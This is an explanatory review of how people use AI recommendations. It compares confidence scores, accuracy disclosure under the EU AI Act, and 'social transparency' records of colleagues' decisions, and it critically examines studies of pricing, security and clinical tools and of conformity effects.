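Showing people the AI's overall accuracy led them to follow it somewhat more often but did not clearly improve their decisions. Case-specific figures made people more selective about following the AI, but also more likely to follow it when it was wrong and the figure was high. Both groups shown case-specific figures did significantly better than people without the AI, who were right 78.0% of the time, although the researchers had collected that group's data separately. The improvement was only one or two more correct decisions out of 40, and the groups with case-specific figures barely did better than the AI alone, which got 32 right.

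Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy for similar people helped users judge the AI's advice slightly better than the confidence score did, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. They had also chosen cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so neither figure could help users spot an error that they would miss with the other. A fairer test would include new clients for whom a tool shows a high confidence score but has a poor record with similar people.

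The users also received less background than the method could have provided. A decision tree can show which facts define a group with many errors, such as a certain occupation and age range. The researchers thought the full tree would overwhelm people, so they showed only a percentage. This may be one reason these users did not report understanding the AI better than the others did. A seller who reads that a tool is 64% accurate "for similar clients" still doesn't know what makes them similar, and would not recognise such a client if the tool were unavailable or its data out of date.

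### What EU law requires providers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some background on accuracy for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, must supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it. Articles 13 and 15 both require these instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, the system's performance for specific groups of people where appropriate, and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output.

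A provider therefore can't satisfy the Act just by stating that a model is "87% accurate". But as Fernandes Machado and Huang point out, the Act treats insurance pricing as high-risk only for life and health insurance, so the duty wouldn't apply to the car insurance screen that Bove and colleagues tested. For life and health insurance pricing, the duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, so companies need to check which date now applies.

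The instructions are also for the organisation that uses the system, and Article 13 doesn't require a confidence score or a warning next to each prediction. An employee deciding on a case may never see the instructions. Even if she does, they can cover only what the provider knows or can foresee, not whether a particular client's budget is frozen.

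## How social transparency works: who did what, when and why

A colleague who dealt with a client last month may know that the client's budget is frozen. Ehsan and colleagues proposed attaching this kind of knowledge to the AI's recommendation, so that the next user sees both.

### The pricing scenario

In the mock-up, the user plays a salesperson who has to offer a client called Scout Inc. a price for access management software. The AI recommends $100 and lists the main facts behind its recommendation, such as the product's cost and the company's quota goals. At this point in the interviews, participants named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

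The interviewer then revealed the social information one block at a time. A summary showed how many colleagues had received the recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. Three records followed, each giving one colleague's name, photo and job title, the date, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether they had made the sale, and a comment with their reasons. Participants then named a price again, and most lowered it.

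Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, retell the scenario with some details from the screen. One of the three colleagues, a director named Jess, had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. They say the summary showed that more than 65% of colleagues had rejected the AI's price. This can differ from the share who did not sell at that price, because a seller who offers the recommended $100 and loses the client has accepted the recommendation without making a sale.

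The elements of these records came from four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who used similar AI systems or had a stake in them. The researchers brought written scenarios from cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which a user wonders whether to accept an AI recommendation. Participants drew possible screens and discussed what they would want to know about the system's other users. Their ideas converged on who did what with the AI, when and why, which they named the "4W". They also suggested free text for the reasons, to capture the nuances of a decision. After four pilot sessions, the researchers chose to show three records per screen, enough for some variety without overwhelming people.

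The four elements are therefore what a small group of people in the technology industry said they wanted. Nobody compared them with other sets, such as one that includes how sure each colleague was.

### The four elements

Participants in the interviews ranked the elements from 1 (most important to their decision) to 4.

| Element | What the mock-up showed | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| What | Whether the colleague accepted the AI's price and made the sale, plus the summary | 1.90 |
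| Why | A comment with the colleague's reasons | 1.97 |
| Who | Name, job title and photo | 3.03 |
| When | Date of the decision | 3.10 |

The top two, "what" and "why", ranked almost equally. Their average ranks differed by 0.07, which is a total of two places across 29 people, so one person swapping them could have produced a tie. The gap between them and the others is much larger, and the order stayed the same when participants thought about their own line of work.

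"What" covers both an action and its outcome. A reader needs both, because a comment alone gives a colleague's opinion without showing the result. If a colleague charged $100 and the client signed, the reader learns that $100 was acceptable, but not whether the client would have paid more. A sale at $60 likewise doesn't show that the client would have refused $100. Participants used the "what" as an overview to decide whether the rest was worth reading.

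Knowing why a colleague made a choice helps the reader judge whether it is relevant to the present case, and so whether to follow it or set it aside. A seller who sees only that most colleagues avoided the AI's price can't tell whether their reasons apply to Scout Inc. or only to their own clients. One seller in the study used the comments to argue for a higher price, noting that the client had paid less in different circumstances and had since grown, so it was time to move the client closer to the more profitable price.

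"Who" helps the reader judge how much weight to give a comment and whom to ask for more information. Several participants wanted to contact the people in the records, and one would have started with the author of the most recent record. Job titles also mattered to them, because a director may know more and be allowed to do more than a new employee. A junior seller who saw Jess's discount without her title might wrongly assume that anyone can sell below cost. Most salespeople welcomed full names and photos, but many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns about them.

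"When" helps people judge whether a reason is likely to still hold. A comment about pandemic budget cuts is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether a colleague wrote it in 2020 or last week. "When" came last in the ranking, but people may have ranked it low because they considered it on its own, and it is mostly useful alongside the comment.

### How a comment changes the meaning of a score

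The same comments would also change how a seller should read a confidence score. Take the earlier example of a pricing tool that is right 90% of the time when a client's budget is normal and 20% of the time when it is frozen. The tool has no budget data. If q is the chance that this client's budget is frozen, the chance that the tool is right is

P(right) = 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.9 − 0.7q

One client in seven has a frozen budget, so a seller who knows nothing more should use q = 1/7, which gives the 80% on the screen. A comment changes q by an amount that depends on who wrote it and when. The values of q below are invented.

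| What the seller reads | Chance of a frozen budget | Chance that the tool is right |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 14% | 80% |
| "Their budget is frozen", from the client's account manager, last week | 90% | 27% |
| The same comment from the account manager, a year ago | 40% | 62% |
| The same comment last week, from someone who heard it second-hand | 30% | 69% |

The tool shows 80% in all four cases, and that figure is still correct as an average over all the clients it scores this way. The comment places this client in a narrower group of clients, for which the average is wrong. Its main advantage over a statistical correction is that it doesn't require a long series of past cases. Three records are far too few to estimate how often the tool is right, but a single comment can describe a condition that the seller can check with a phone call.

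Comments can also justify relying more on the AI's recommendation. If a colleague comments that a client values a long relationship with the company and rarely haggles, the recommended price may be safer than a reader would judge from the score alone.

### Three levels of context

Ehsan and colleagues concluded from about 29 hours of interviews that records of who did what, when and why make three levels of context visible. The technological context is the AI's earlier outputs and what people did with them. The decision context is knowledge that bears on the case at hand. The organisational context is the company's norms and who in it knows what.

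A single record can contribute to all three. A seller might learn from Jess's sale that the tool's prices can be too high in a crisis, that customers have had their budgets cut, and that this company will accept a loss to keep a customer. One participant drew the last conclusion, saying that "relationship matters to this company".

At the technological level, participants felt that the records gave them a more realistic idea of the AI's performance. A full log of recommendations and results could do this better, because it would show how often the tool is right for each type of client. Participants also described trusting the AI because a colleague they trust uses it, which one of them called "transitive trust." This can be sensible if the colleague has checked the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand the system, and it can turn into conformity.

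Comments are hardest to replace at the level of the decision. Participants spoke of "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge people pick up on the job and from colleagues, such as a client's quirks. Much of it changes too fast or concerns too few cases for developers to build into a model. Participants used it to look for facts the AI had not considered and to compare the present case with earlier ones, as did the seller who argued for a higher price.

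The organisational level has little to do with whether the AI is right. A seller who learns that directors approve steep discounts may offer a different price even if the tool's estimate is perfect. Participants also expected the records to help them find experts, train newcomers and reconstruct decisions after something went wrong. These uses are plausible, but the interviews show only that people expected them after reading three invented records.

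### Security centres and hospitals

Eleven of the 29 participants worked in cybersecurity, and all 11 were frustrated that they could not see how their peers used the AI's recommendations. Analysts in a security operations centre have to decide which alerts to escalate, and many are false alarms. One participant said that new analysts escalate everything out of fear. Records of how experienced colleagues closed similar alerts could show them which ones are usually harmless on a particular client's network. Some teams already kept such records by hand. One kept a timeline of past false alarms, and another linked its incident reports to a chat channel.

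Security staff also wanted protection from blame. One said that knowing even one other person had done something similar with the AI "distributes the risk". In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan describes a company that built an accurate AI tool to help analysts close forgotten openings in a firewall. The tool explained its decisions, but hardly anyone used it. The analysts told him that they, not the machine, would suffer the consequences of a mistake. He writes that engagement "shot through the roof" after the company added a version of social transparency. He gives no figures, and people who feel safer using a tool do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

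More recent fieldwork supports the claim that this work depends on local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an AI agent that searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. They left the final decision to the analysts because it depended on knowing the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts.

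The analysts in this centre could also edit the agent's instructions, for example to change the order of its checks or tell it when to abandon a line of inquiry. This put some of their crew knowledge into the AI itself rather than into notes beside its output. Several data scientists interviewed by Ehsan and colleagues had similarly wanted to feed their coworkers' comments back into the model. A language model can now read such comments directly. If a pricing tool did so, its score could take a frozen budget into account, provided somebody had written a comment about it.

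Ehsan and colleagues' four participants from radiology and oncology were three people who design systems for doctors and one doctor who was also a data scientist. One designer, who worked in oncology, compared the comments to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss difficult cancer cases and agree on a treatment. The doctor thought that physicians most need an explanation when they disagree with the AI, and that colleagues' views on similar recommendations could help them then.

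In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a clinic in Singapore where an AI sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The doctors complained that the AI lacked clinical context and couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so it would still mark a patient's lung as abnormal when an infection was clearing up. A tool that used earlier X-rays, which are usually on file, might solve this problem without comments from colleagues.

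Some of these doctors had gained confidence in the AI from colleagues' stories, such as one about a collapsed lung it had spotted. But one doctor pointed out that a tool can be popular and still be wrong, and that she would be the one calling the patient back. The doctors worried less about liability because a radiologist still checked every X-ray. To them, sharing the risk meant that a second person was responsible for the same patient. A record of what colleagues did with other patients can't provide that.

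Doctors may also prefer a conversation to a record. In *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners*, general practitioners said they would welcome a way to talk to colleagues through the software. A conversation lets them describe their current patient instead of relying on what someone chose to write down about an earlier one.

### Does a colleague's comment explain the AI?

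The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) quotes a definition of explainable AI as methods that "reveal how AI decisions are formed". Someone who accepts this definition will object that social transparency doesn't belong in the field, because a comment about a client's budget doesn't show how the AI reached its decision.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) offers a way to make the objection precise. Under its approach, researchers state what they want to explain, which could be the model's prediction or the real-world quantity it predicts, and what they want to explain it by. The connection should usually be causal, so that changing the explaining fact would change the thing explained. The pricing tool has no budget data and would have recommended $100 whether or not the client's budget was frozen. The frozen budget therefore can't explain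 the recommendation, although it may explain why the client would refuse to pay that price.

The seller in the scenario could ask at least three questions:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Why did the tool recommend $100? | The model's inputs, such as cost and quota, and how it weighs them |
| Why did Jess charge less? | The budget cuts and her wish to keep the customer |
| Why should I accept the tool's price for this client? | Both of the above, plus what the seller knows about the client |

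Ehsan and colleagues reply that users are asking the last question. Their workshops began with it, and their broad definition of an explanation covers any answer to it. They also argue that an AI system in a company consists of the software and the people who work with it, which they call a "human-AI assemblage". On this view, an account of the algorithm explains only part of the system. Some participants found this persuasive. "People are black boxes too," said one security analyst, who liked the idea of explaining both the people and the software.

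They are right about what users want to know, but redefining the system doesn't answer the objection. If the sellers are part of the system, Jess's comment explains what one person in it did, but it still doesn't explain how the tool arrived at $100. Ehsan and Riedl note that companies can add the four elements to any recommendation, even when nobody can look inside the model. This is an advantage now that so many companies use language models they can't inspect. It also supports the critics, because a comment can't explain how the model arrived at $100 if the comment would be equally true however the model worked.

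However, the objection doesn't apply to every comment. A colleague who writes "the tool never allows for frozen budgets" is describing the model's behaviour, which she may have worked out by comparing its prices with what clients could pay. Her comment helps explain why the tool's prices are too high for some clients.

Social facts can also help cause a model's output. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses an algorithm that underestimates health risks for patients of one racial group. A feature importance explanation would show that the algorithm relies on past healthcare costs, but not that members of this group had low costs because they could not afford care. That inequality shaped the data and therefore the predictions, so unlike the client's budget, it is a cause of the model's output. Jess's discount would also become a cause if the developers later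 trained the tool on her sale.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that clinicians need an "institutional explanation" of why they should rely on a medical AI system. This covers how its designers tested it, whom they consulted and who checks it over time. Without it, in their view, neither an accuracy score nor an explanation of a single output means much to a clinician. They cite a Google system for detecting an eye disease that was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images but often failed on the poorer images that nurses took in practice. A nurse who knew which images the developers had used would know when to disregard the 90% figure.

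This resembles the claim that a confidence figure is only a number, but here the missing background comes from the institutions that build and run the system, not from other users. That background also explains why anyone should rely on the system at all, which is different from explaining the output or the decision.

Much of the disagreement is about who the explanation is for. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) observe that researchers increasingly treat explainability as dependent on context, audience and purpose, and warn that they may misunderstand one another without a common definition. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) write that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, while explainable AI research treats it as an end in itself and concentrates on the algorithm.

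An auditor who suspects that the pricing tool discriminates against certain clients needs to know why it recommended $100, which sellers' comments cannot explain. But a seller needs to know whether $100 suits this client. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that designers separate the two kinds of information on the screen, with one area explaining how the AI reached its result and another showing social information that supports the result or warns against it.

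The seller has her own reason to want both the comment and the tool's list of inputs. If she reads in the comment that the client's budget is frozen and lowers the price, she may be correcting for something the tool has already taken into account. She can't find that out from the comment, but she might from the list of inputs.

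## What tests of social transparency have found

Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 participants about the mock-up pricing tool. They noted each participant's price and confidence rating before and after showing them the records of what coworkers had done.

### Prices before and after the records

| | Before the records | After the records | People who changed this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 | 26 of 29 lowered it |
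| Standard deviation of prices | $57.2 | $15.8 | |
| Mean confidence in their own price (1 to 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 | 24 of 29 raised it |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 1.7 | 0.9 | |

The standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically were from the mean, so prices were much closer together the second time. The number of people who lowered their price is better evidence than the fall in the mean, because prices varied so much at the start that a few very high ones could account for much of the fall. One person going from $350 to $75, for example, would lower the mean by more than $9. If each person had been equally likely to raise or lower the price, 26 or more of the 29 would lower it in only about one in 130,000 such studies, so something in the interview made people charge less.

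Some participants also trusted the AI less after seeing the records, but felt more confident in themselves. A designer called the records "almost like a reality check" because they showed that the AI wasn't perfect.

The study can't show how much of this the records caused, because every participant read them before naming a second price. All participants saw the same records in the same order, and the interviewer talked them through each one. Before naming their second price, they also gave their three main reactions to the new features, which may have suggested that the features ought to matter. About 20 of the 29 participants were not salespeople and were pricing a product they had never sold, so almost any further information might have changed their minds.

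The loss of trust is also hard to interpret. Everyone read in the summary at the top of the records that most colleagues had rejected the AI's price, and trusted the tool less, as one would expect. Nobody saw a version in which most colleagues had accepted the price and made the sale. To find out whether such records help people trust an AI when they should, researchers would need to include cases in which the AI is right. The interviewer did not ask factual questions to test whether people understood how the tool arrived at $100.

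There was also no correct price, so a lower one was not necessarily better. Suppose the software costs the company $60 per sale (an invented figure). A sale at $100 then earns $40 and a sale at $74 earns $14, so the lower price earns more on average only if the client is nearly three times as likely to accept it (for example, 86% instead of 30%). A company might still prefer the discount if it helped keep the customer, but the mock-up did not show how much that was worth.

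Ehsan and colleagues call their study formative and write that social transparency could "potentially" help people trust AI appropriately and make better decisions. Three years later, Ehsan and Riedl dropped the "potentially" when they cited the same interviews, and reported that the records had helped people do both.

### Relevant facts or an anchor?

Prices may have dropped because people learned something relevant about the sale, such as that customers had less money during the pandemic. Or people may have anchored on their colleagues' prices, whether or not those prices were relevant. The main results fit both explanations.

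| Result | If people learned relevant facts | If people anchored on colleagues' discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Most prices fell | The facts suggested that $100 was too high | The discounts pulled their estimates down |
| Prices moved closer together | Everyone learned the same facts | Everyone saw the same discounts |
| Confidence rose | They knew more about the sale | They had company in charging less |
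| Some people trusted the AI less | It had missed something important | Most colleagues had rejected its price |

Participants' comments give some support to the first explanation. The designer mentioned having more variables to consider, "like, the whole pandemic thing". The seller who argued for a higher price did so because the client's circumstances had changed. Someone who had merely anchored on the discounts would have had no reason to make that distinction. But people are often unaware of anchoring, so these comments can't rule it out.

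The same designer made another comment that fits neither explanation neatly, saying that a discount from a director, Jess, "gives [them] the permission to do the same". A seller can learn from Jess's discount how low a price the company allows, which is relevant, but not how much this client would pay. A seller who treats the permission as a recommendation could give a discount unnecessarily.

Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing the reasons in the records while keeping the prices the same. One group would read that Jess had cut the price because of a budget crisis that also affected Scout Inc., and another that she had cut it to compensate a different client for a late delivery. Only the first group should lower its prices much if people use the facts, but both groups should if people anchor on the recorded prices.

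The rise in confidence from 6.4 to 8.3 is also a poor guide to whether people decided well. Whether it was a good result depends on whether the prices improved or got worse.

### Two companies that added the records

Two companies later tried social transparency in real work, one in sales and the other in cybersecurity. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes both projects. The "sociotechnical gap" is the difference between what people need from a system socially and what it can support technically. The researchers developed questions for studying this gap from the sales project and a case study in mental health, then used the questions in the cybersecurity project. The questions cover technical topics (the data, the model and its explanations) and social ones (trust, people's ability to act on explanations, and values).

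One company had spent $5 million on a pricing tool the researchers call Kuro. It was 90% accurate and showed a confidence level and the three most important factors next to each recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it. One seller asked, "How is it confident? Confidence with respect to what?" Less experienced sellers thought of Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. More experienced sellers thought they knew better. Sellers who overruled it faced audits and needed extra approvals.

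The researchers began with a shared online spreadsheet. For every borderline recommendation, sellers noted whether they had accepted it and gave a tweet-length reason. The sheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and sellers began voting for useful comments. The company then built the records into Kuro, so sellers could see who else had done what, when and why.

The other company had spent $10 million on Atlas, which appears to be the firewall tool that Ehsan described in The Gradient. Security analysts were afraid to use it because a colleague had been fired after following a mistaken recommendation. They designed their own version of the records, which showed whether the decision had dealt with the threat, when the tool's data had last been updated, and the colleague's years of experience but not their name. They also chose a standard template for the reasons instead of the free-form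 comments used in the mock-up.

| | Kuro (sales) | Atlas (security) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Engagement before | 10% | 2% |
| Engagement with the spreadsheet | 42% | not used |
| Engagement with built-in records | 87% | 93% within a month, then 94% on average over four months |

These are large changes in real workplaces, and at Atlas the increase lasted for months, so the records very likely contributed something. Kuro also comes closest to testing the effect of adding social information to a confidence score, since sellers had the score all along and most still ignored the tool.

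The figures can't show how much the records contributed, because neither company had a comparison group. Atlas introduced the records alongside other changes that addressed the same fears. It renegotiated liability with the vendor to reduce the burden on analysts, revised their training and told them more about the tool's data and limits. Analysts who no longer expected to be fired for the AI's mistakes would have had good reason to use it even if they never read a colleague's comment.

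Kuro's spreadsheet is a clearer case, but some of the rise from 10% to 42% could have come from the logging itself, because asking people to log what they did with recommendations gives them a reason to look at them. The sellers also knew that researchers were trying to fix the tool. The company could easily have had a control group by giving the built-in records to randomly chosen sales teams first. It would have had to choose whole teams, because sellers who work together would pass the information on.

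Engagement is also a weak measure of success. The paper does not define what counted as engagement by a seller, and it reports neither sales won nor breaches prevented. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that even how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Usage shows even less, because a person who accepts every wrong recommendation is still using the tool.

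One of the measures covered in the review would be more informative. Researchers record the user's own answer before showing the AI's, and then calculate

accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final answers ÷ all cases where user and AI first disagreed

Suppose a seller and a tool disagree about 40 quotes, and the tool is right about 25 and the seller about 15. Her accuracy on these quotes is 62.5% if she always follows the tool, 37.5% if she never does, and 87.5% if her colleagues' notes help her choose correctly on 35 of them. She would count as using the tool in all three situations. Neither company reported accuracy on disagreements like these, and the pricing interviews couldn't have measured it because there was no correct price to compare with.

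Sellers said they understood Kuro better with the records, and analysts said Atlas had become easier to understand. In the experiments on background information, however, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had learned. Ehsan and colleagues also held a two-day workshop with 23 people, including engineers, designers and managers, who found the questions about the gap useful. Their response is evidence about the process for finding problems, not about the records. In the case study of a mental health tool that analyses patients' social media posts, the researchers proposed showing clinicians how their colleagues used its findings but did not test this.

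*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) doubts that mapping the gap will solve the basic problems of explainable AI, which it traces to a paradox in the field's whole approach. This criticism matters less to a company that only wants its analysts to use a tool well, since better tests of the records would help the company whether or not the field is sound.

### Similar names for different things

Some studies with similar titles don't test records of other users. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues asked 350 people in the UK about online advertisements chosen by an AI. Their "social" explanations were statements about privacy or about certification by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. A technical explanation listed how much each factor, such as search history, counted towards showing the ad. Some explanations combined a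 social statement with a line about the user's earlier searches.

Participants rated from 0 to 5 how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions, and the two ratings averaged 2.32. No type of explanation clearly produced more trust overall, but the effect depended on how people rated their own digital skills. The technical explanation produced the most trust among people who rated their skills as excellent and the least among those who rated them as satisfactory. Combined explanations produced more trust than purely social ones.

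These statements resemble the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning wanted for medical AI, and the result suggests that the same explanation won't suit everyone. But the study measured only trust, not whether the system deserved it. The ads weren't tailored to the participants, so the explanations described a selection process that hadn't taken place. Kroeger and colleagues warn that a system isn't necessarily trustworthy just because an explanation leads people to trust it.

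In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) use "social" in yet another sense. They built a robot that moves around people without getting in their way and describes aloud what its camera captures, while a screen highlights the parts of the image that mattered. Of the 30 people who watched it, 73% said the explanations helped them understand its decisions, and 67% said the explanations increased their trust. The robot did not show what other people had done with it, so the experiment did not test social transparency in the sense used here.

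The robot's explanations give another reason to be careful with self-reported understanding. A language model wrote them and was instructed to end each one with a random but suitable phrase about changing course. People could therefore feel they understood the robot's decision even though that part of the explanation didn't come from its navigation system.

### Extending the idea to language models

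Records of colleagues' decisions are easiest to use when several people get similar recommendations, as sellers do when they deal with the same client. Chatbots, however, often answer questions nobody in the company has asked before. In February 2023, Ehsan and Riedl had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers. It made up the authors' names and added a third dimension to a two-dimensional framework, an error Ehsan almost missed. A colleague's note could have warned him that ChatGPT invents details, but it could have identified the errors only if the colleague had already checked the same summary.

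For such cases, Ehsan and Riedl suggest that the system also ask the model several related questions whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, the user has reason to doubt the original answer. This is closer to testing the model than to sharing experience, and it works for someone who has no colleagues.

*Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) adds a fifth element, "which", to social transparency's who, what, when and why. "Which" covers the role and personality that designers give a language model, and those that a user believes it has. For example, a company might design a chatbot to offer emotional support, while a user with depression treats it as a psychiatrist. The user may then expect expert treatment and genuine concern, and act on advice that the designers never meant the chatbot to give.

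Ferrario and colleagues propose that companies publish lists of suitable and unsuitable roles for their systems. Software could also show a warning when it finds signs in a conversation that the user has misunderstood the chatbot's role. They suggest comparing these warnings with a fixed disclaimer but have not done so.

Part of the argument is that language models lack the understanding a psychiatrist needs. Readers who disagree can still accept the proposal, because a chatbot may be unsuitable for other reasons, such as having no authority to prescribe medicine. It is less clear that "which" belongs with the other four elements, because those describe what other people did with the AI. "Which" describes what the AI is for, and a designer could explain that without consulting earlier users.

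The fifth element could still affect how someone reads a confidence score. A person who sees "85% confident" from a supposed psychiatrist may take it for a clinical judgement, although the system is only estimating how likely its answer is to match a reference text. Nobody appears to have tested whether stating the role prevents this.

### The missing trial

We found no trial that varies confidence scores and colleagues' records separately. The closest recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), had people make 50 predictions with advice from several AIs, and measured the accuracy of their decisions and the pressure they felt to conform. It also recorded people's own first answers, as a trial of social transparency would need to, but the advice came from AI systems rather than from colleagues who had used one.

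A suitable trial would have four groups, as in this invented example.

| Correct decisions | Without colleagues' records | With colleagues' records |
|---|---|---|
| Without a confidence score | 60% | 72% |
| With a confidence score | 65% | 80% |

The records add 15 percentage points for people who see the score and 12 for people who don't. The claim that context gives the number meaning depends on the difference between these two effects:

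(80 − 65) − (72 − 60) = 3 points

The other 12 points come from information that would have helped anyway. A difference of zero would mean that the score and the records each help separately, and a negative one would mean that they partly replace each other, as the screens and the explanation seemed to do in the Mars landing experiment.

Detecting a difference like this takes many participants. Suppose individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about a dozen people per group to detect the 12-point benefit of the records alone, but about 350 per group, or 1,400 in total, to detect the 3-point difference.

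The choice of cases would matter as much as the number of people. The AI would have to be right in some cases and wrong in others, and colleagues would sometimes have to misjudge it. If every record warned against a bad recommendation, as the mock-up's summary seemed to do, people could score well by rejecting everything the AI recommended.

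## How records of other people's choices can mislead or fail

A seller who reads that most of her colleagues rejected a tool's price may learn something about the client, such as a frozen budget. Or she may just copy them because they are the majority, or because one of them is a director or a friend. Psychologists call the first kind of influence informational and the second normative. Several of the people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed worried about normative influence, and one was reluctant to use such records in hiring, where groupthink could do more harm than in sales.

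Outward compliance is hard to tell from a real change of mind, since a seller who follows others' choices lowers her price either way. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, suggests that people who faced a human majority complied outwardly without really changing their minds. AI recommendations that came with reasons produced about as much conformity as the majority did. Giving a reason can therefore make people more willing to follow advice, which is useful only if the reason is good.

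### Popularity, accuracy and advice

Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had people solve timed mazes and offered them, for a fee, help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Information about other people's use of the algorithm had a larger effect on whether participants bought it than information about its accuracy. Participants who adopted it after learning about other people's use were more engaged and solved the mazes better than those who adopted it without any information about it.

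*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023) tested whether an algorithm's popularity affects people's willingness to use it when they already know its accuracy. The 254 participants had to forecast ten prices of a stock, and chose beforehand whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the algorithm's. They all read that the algorithm had come within 10% of the real price in six out of ten past cases. Half also read that few earlier users had chosen it, and the other half that most had. In the first group, 66 of 127 people (52%) chose the algorithm, compared with 83 of 127 (65%) in the second. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points. No group went without a popularity figure, so the experiment can't show whether the high figure attracted people or the low one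 put them off.

The popularity figures contained almost no information about the algorithm. They came from a preliminary survey of 29 people, whom Judek split in half by how much they liked working with technology. In one half 36% had used the algorithm and in the other 71%, which matches 5 and 10 people out of 14. A gap between such small groups could easily be chance, and both halves had the same algorithm. People who chose the algorithm earned more because its average error was 8.6%, compared with 18.5% for those who relied on their own forecasts, but a high popularity figure could just as well have led them to choose a bad algorithm.

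Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared an algorithm's advice with a crowd's. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and answered again. The advice supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people", but the number was the same. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

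weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's, and the gap grew by 0.04 on hard photographs. In the second, where everyone received both kinds of advice, the average gap was 0.07 and came mainly from the hard photographs. In the third, half the advice was bad, giving twice the true number. People gave bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm.

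These results are compatible because the experiments tested different decisions. In the maze and stock experiments, people followed the crowd when deciding whether to use an algorithm at all. In the photograph experiments, they decided how far to adopt an answer, and they preferred the algorithm's to the crowd's. A person can trust an algorithm's answer more than a crowd's and still look to the crowd to decide whether the algorithm is worth using.

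A record of a colleague's choice can affect both decisions. A director's rejection of the tool's price counts against the tool, and the price she charged instead is a rival answer. The photograph experiments suggest that a rival answer from anonymous strangers influences people less than the tool's own answer. They don't show how people respond to a colleague they know, who may have met the client and gives a reason.

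*Algorithm Aversion* studied a large ridesharing platform that introduced an algorithm to recommend where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when other drivers' actions contradicted it, which the researchers describe as herding. They were also less likely to follow one that did not fit their own experience of that place and time. Both responses could be sensible, because other drivers may have seen something the algorithm missed, and a recommendation that makes the whole platform more efficient may not suit an individual driver.

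### Superiors and second opinions

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested whether a superior's example matters more than colleagues' example. In the UK, 245 people read a story in which they were new at a consulting firm and saw either their superior or their colleagues using an AI tool or asking a senior analyst for help. In the story, they then did the same or the opposite, and the client complained about the result. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

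Going against others' example raised regret by 0.25 points. Using AI raised it by 1.14 points when others had asked the analyst, but by only 0.62 when others had used AI. Whether a superior or colleagues had set the example made no significant difference. Average regret was about 0.15 points higher with a superior, but this held whether or not people followed the example, so there was no sign that going against a superior felt worse than going against colleagues.

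Participants' choices were fixed by the story, so the study measures how people expect to feel after a failure, not whom they would follow. It does suggest a motive for copying that is unrelated to the client: a seller who charges what everyone else charged has less to regret if the sale falls through.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured actual decisions. People judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of each review, without a reason. This made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but reject more of its right ones. With peers who usually agreed with the AI, the changes were 12.0 and 6.1 percentage points. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, the effect on accuracy was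 roughly

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 points

which is too small to distinguish from no effect. If people reacted the same way to other systems, such second opinions would help only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

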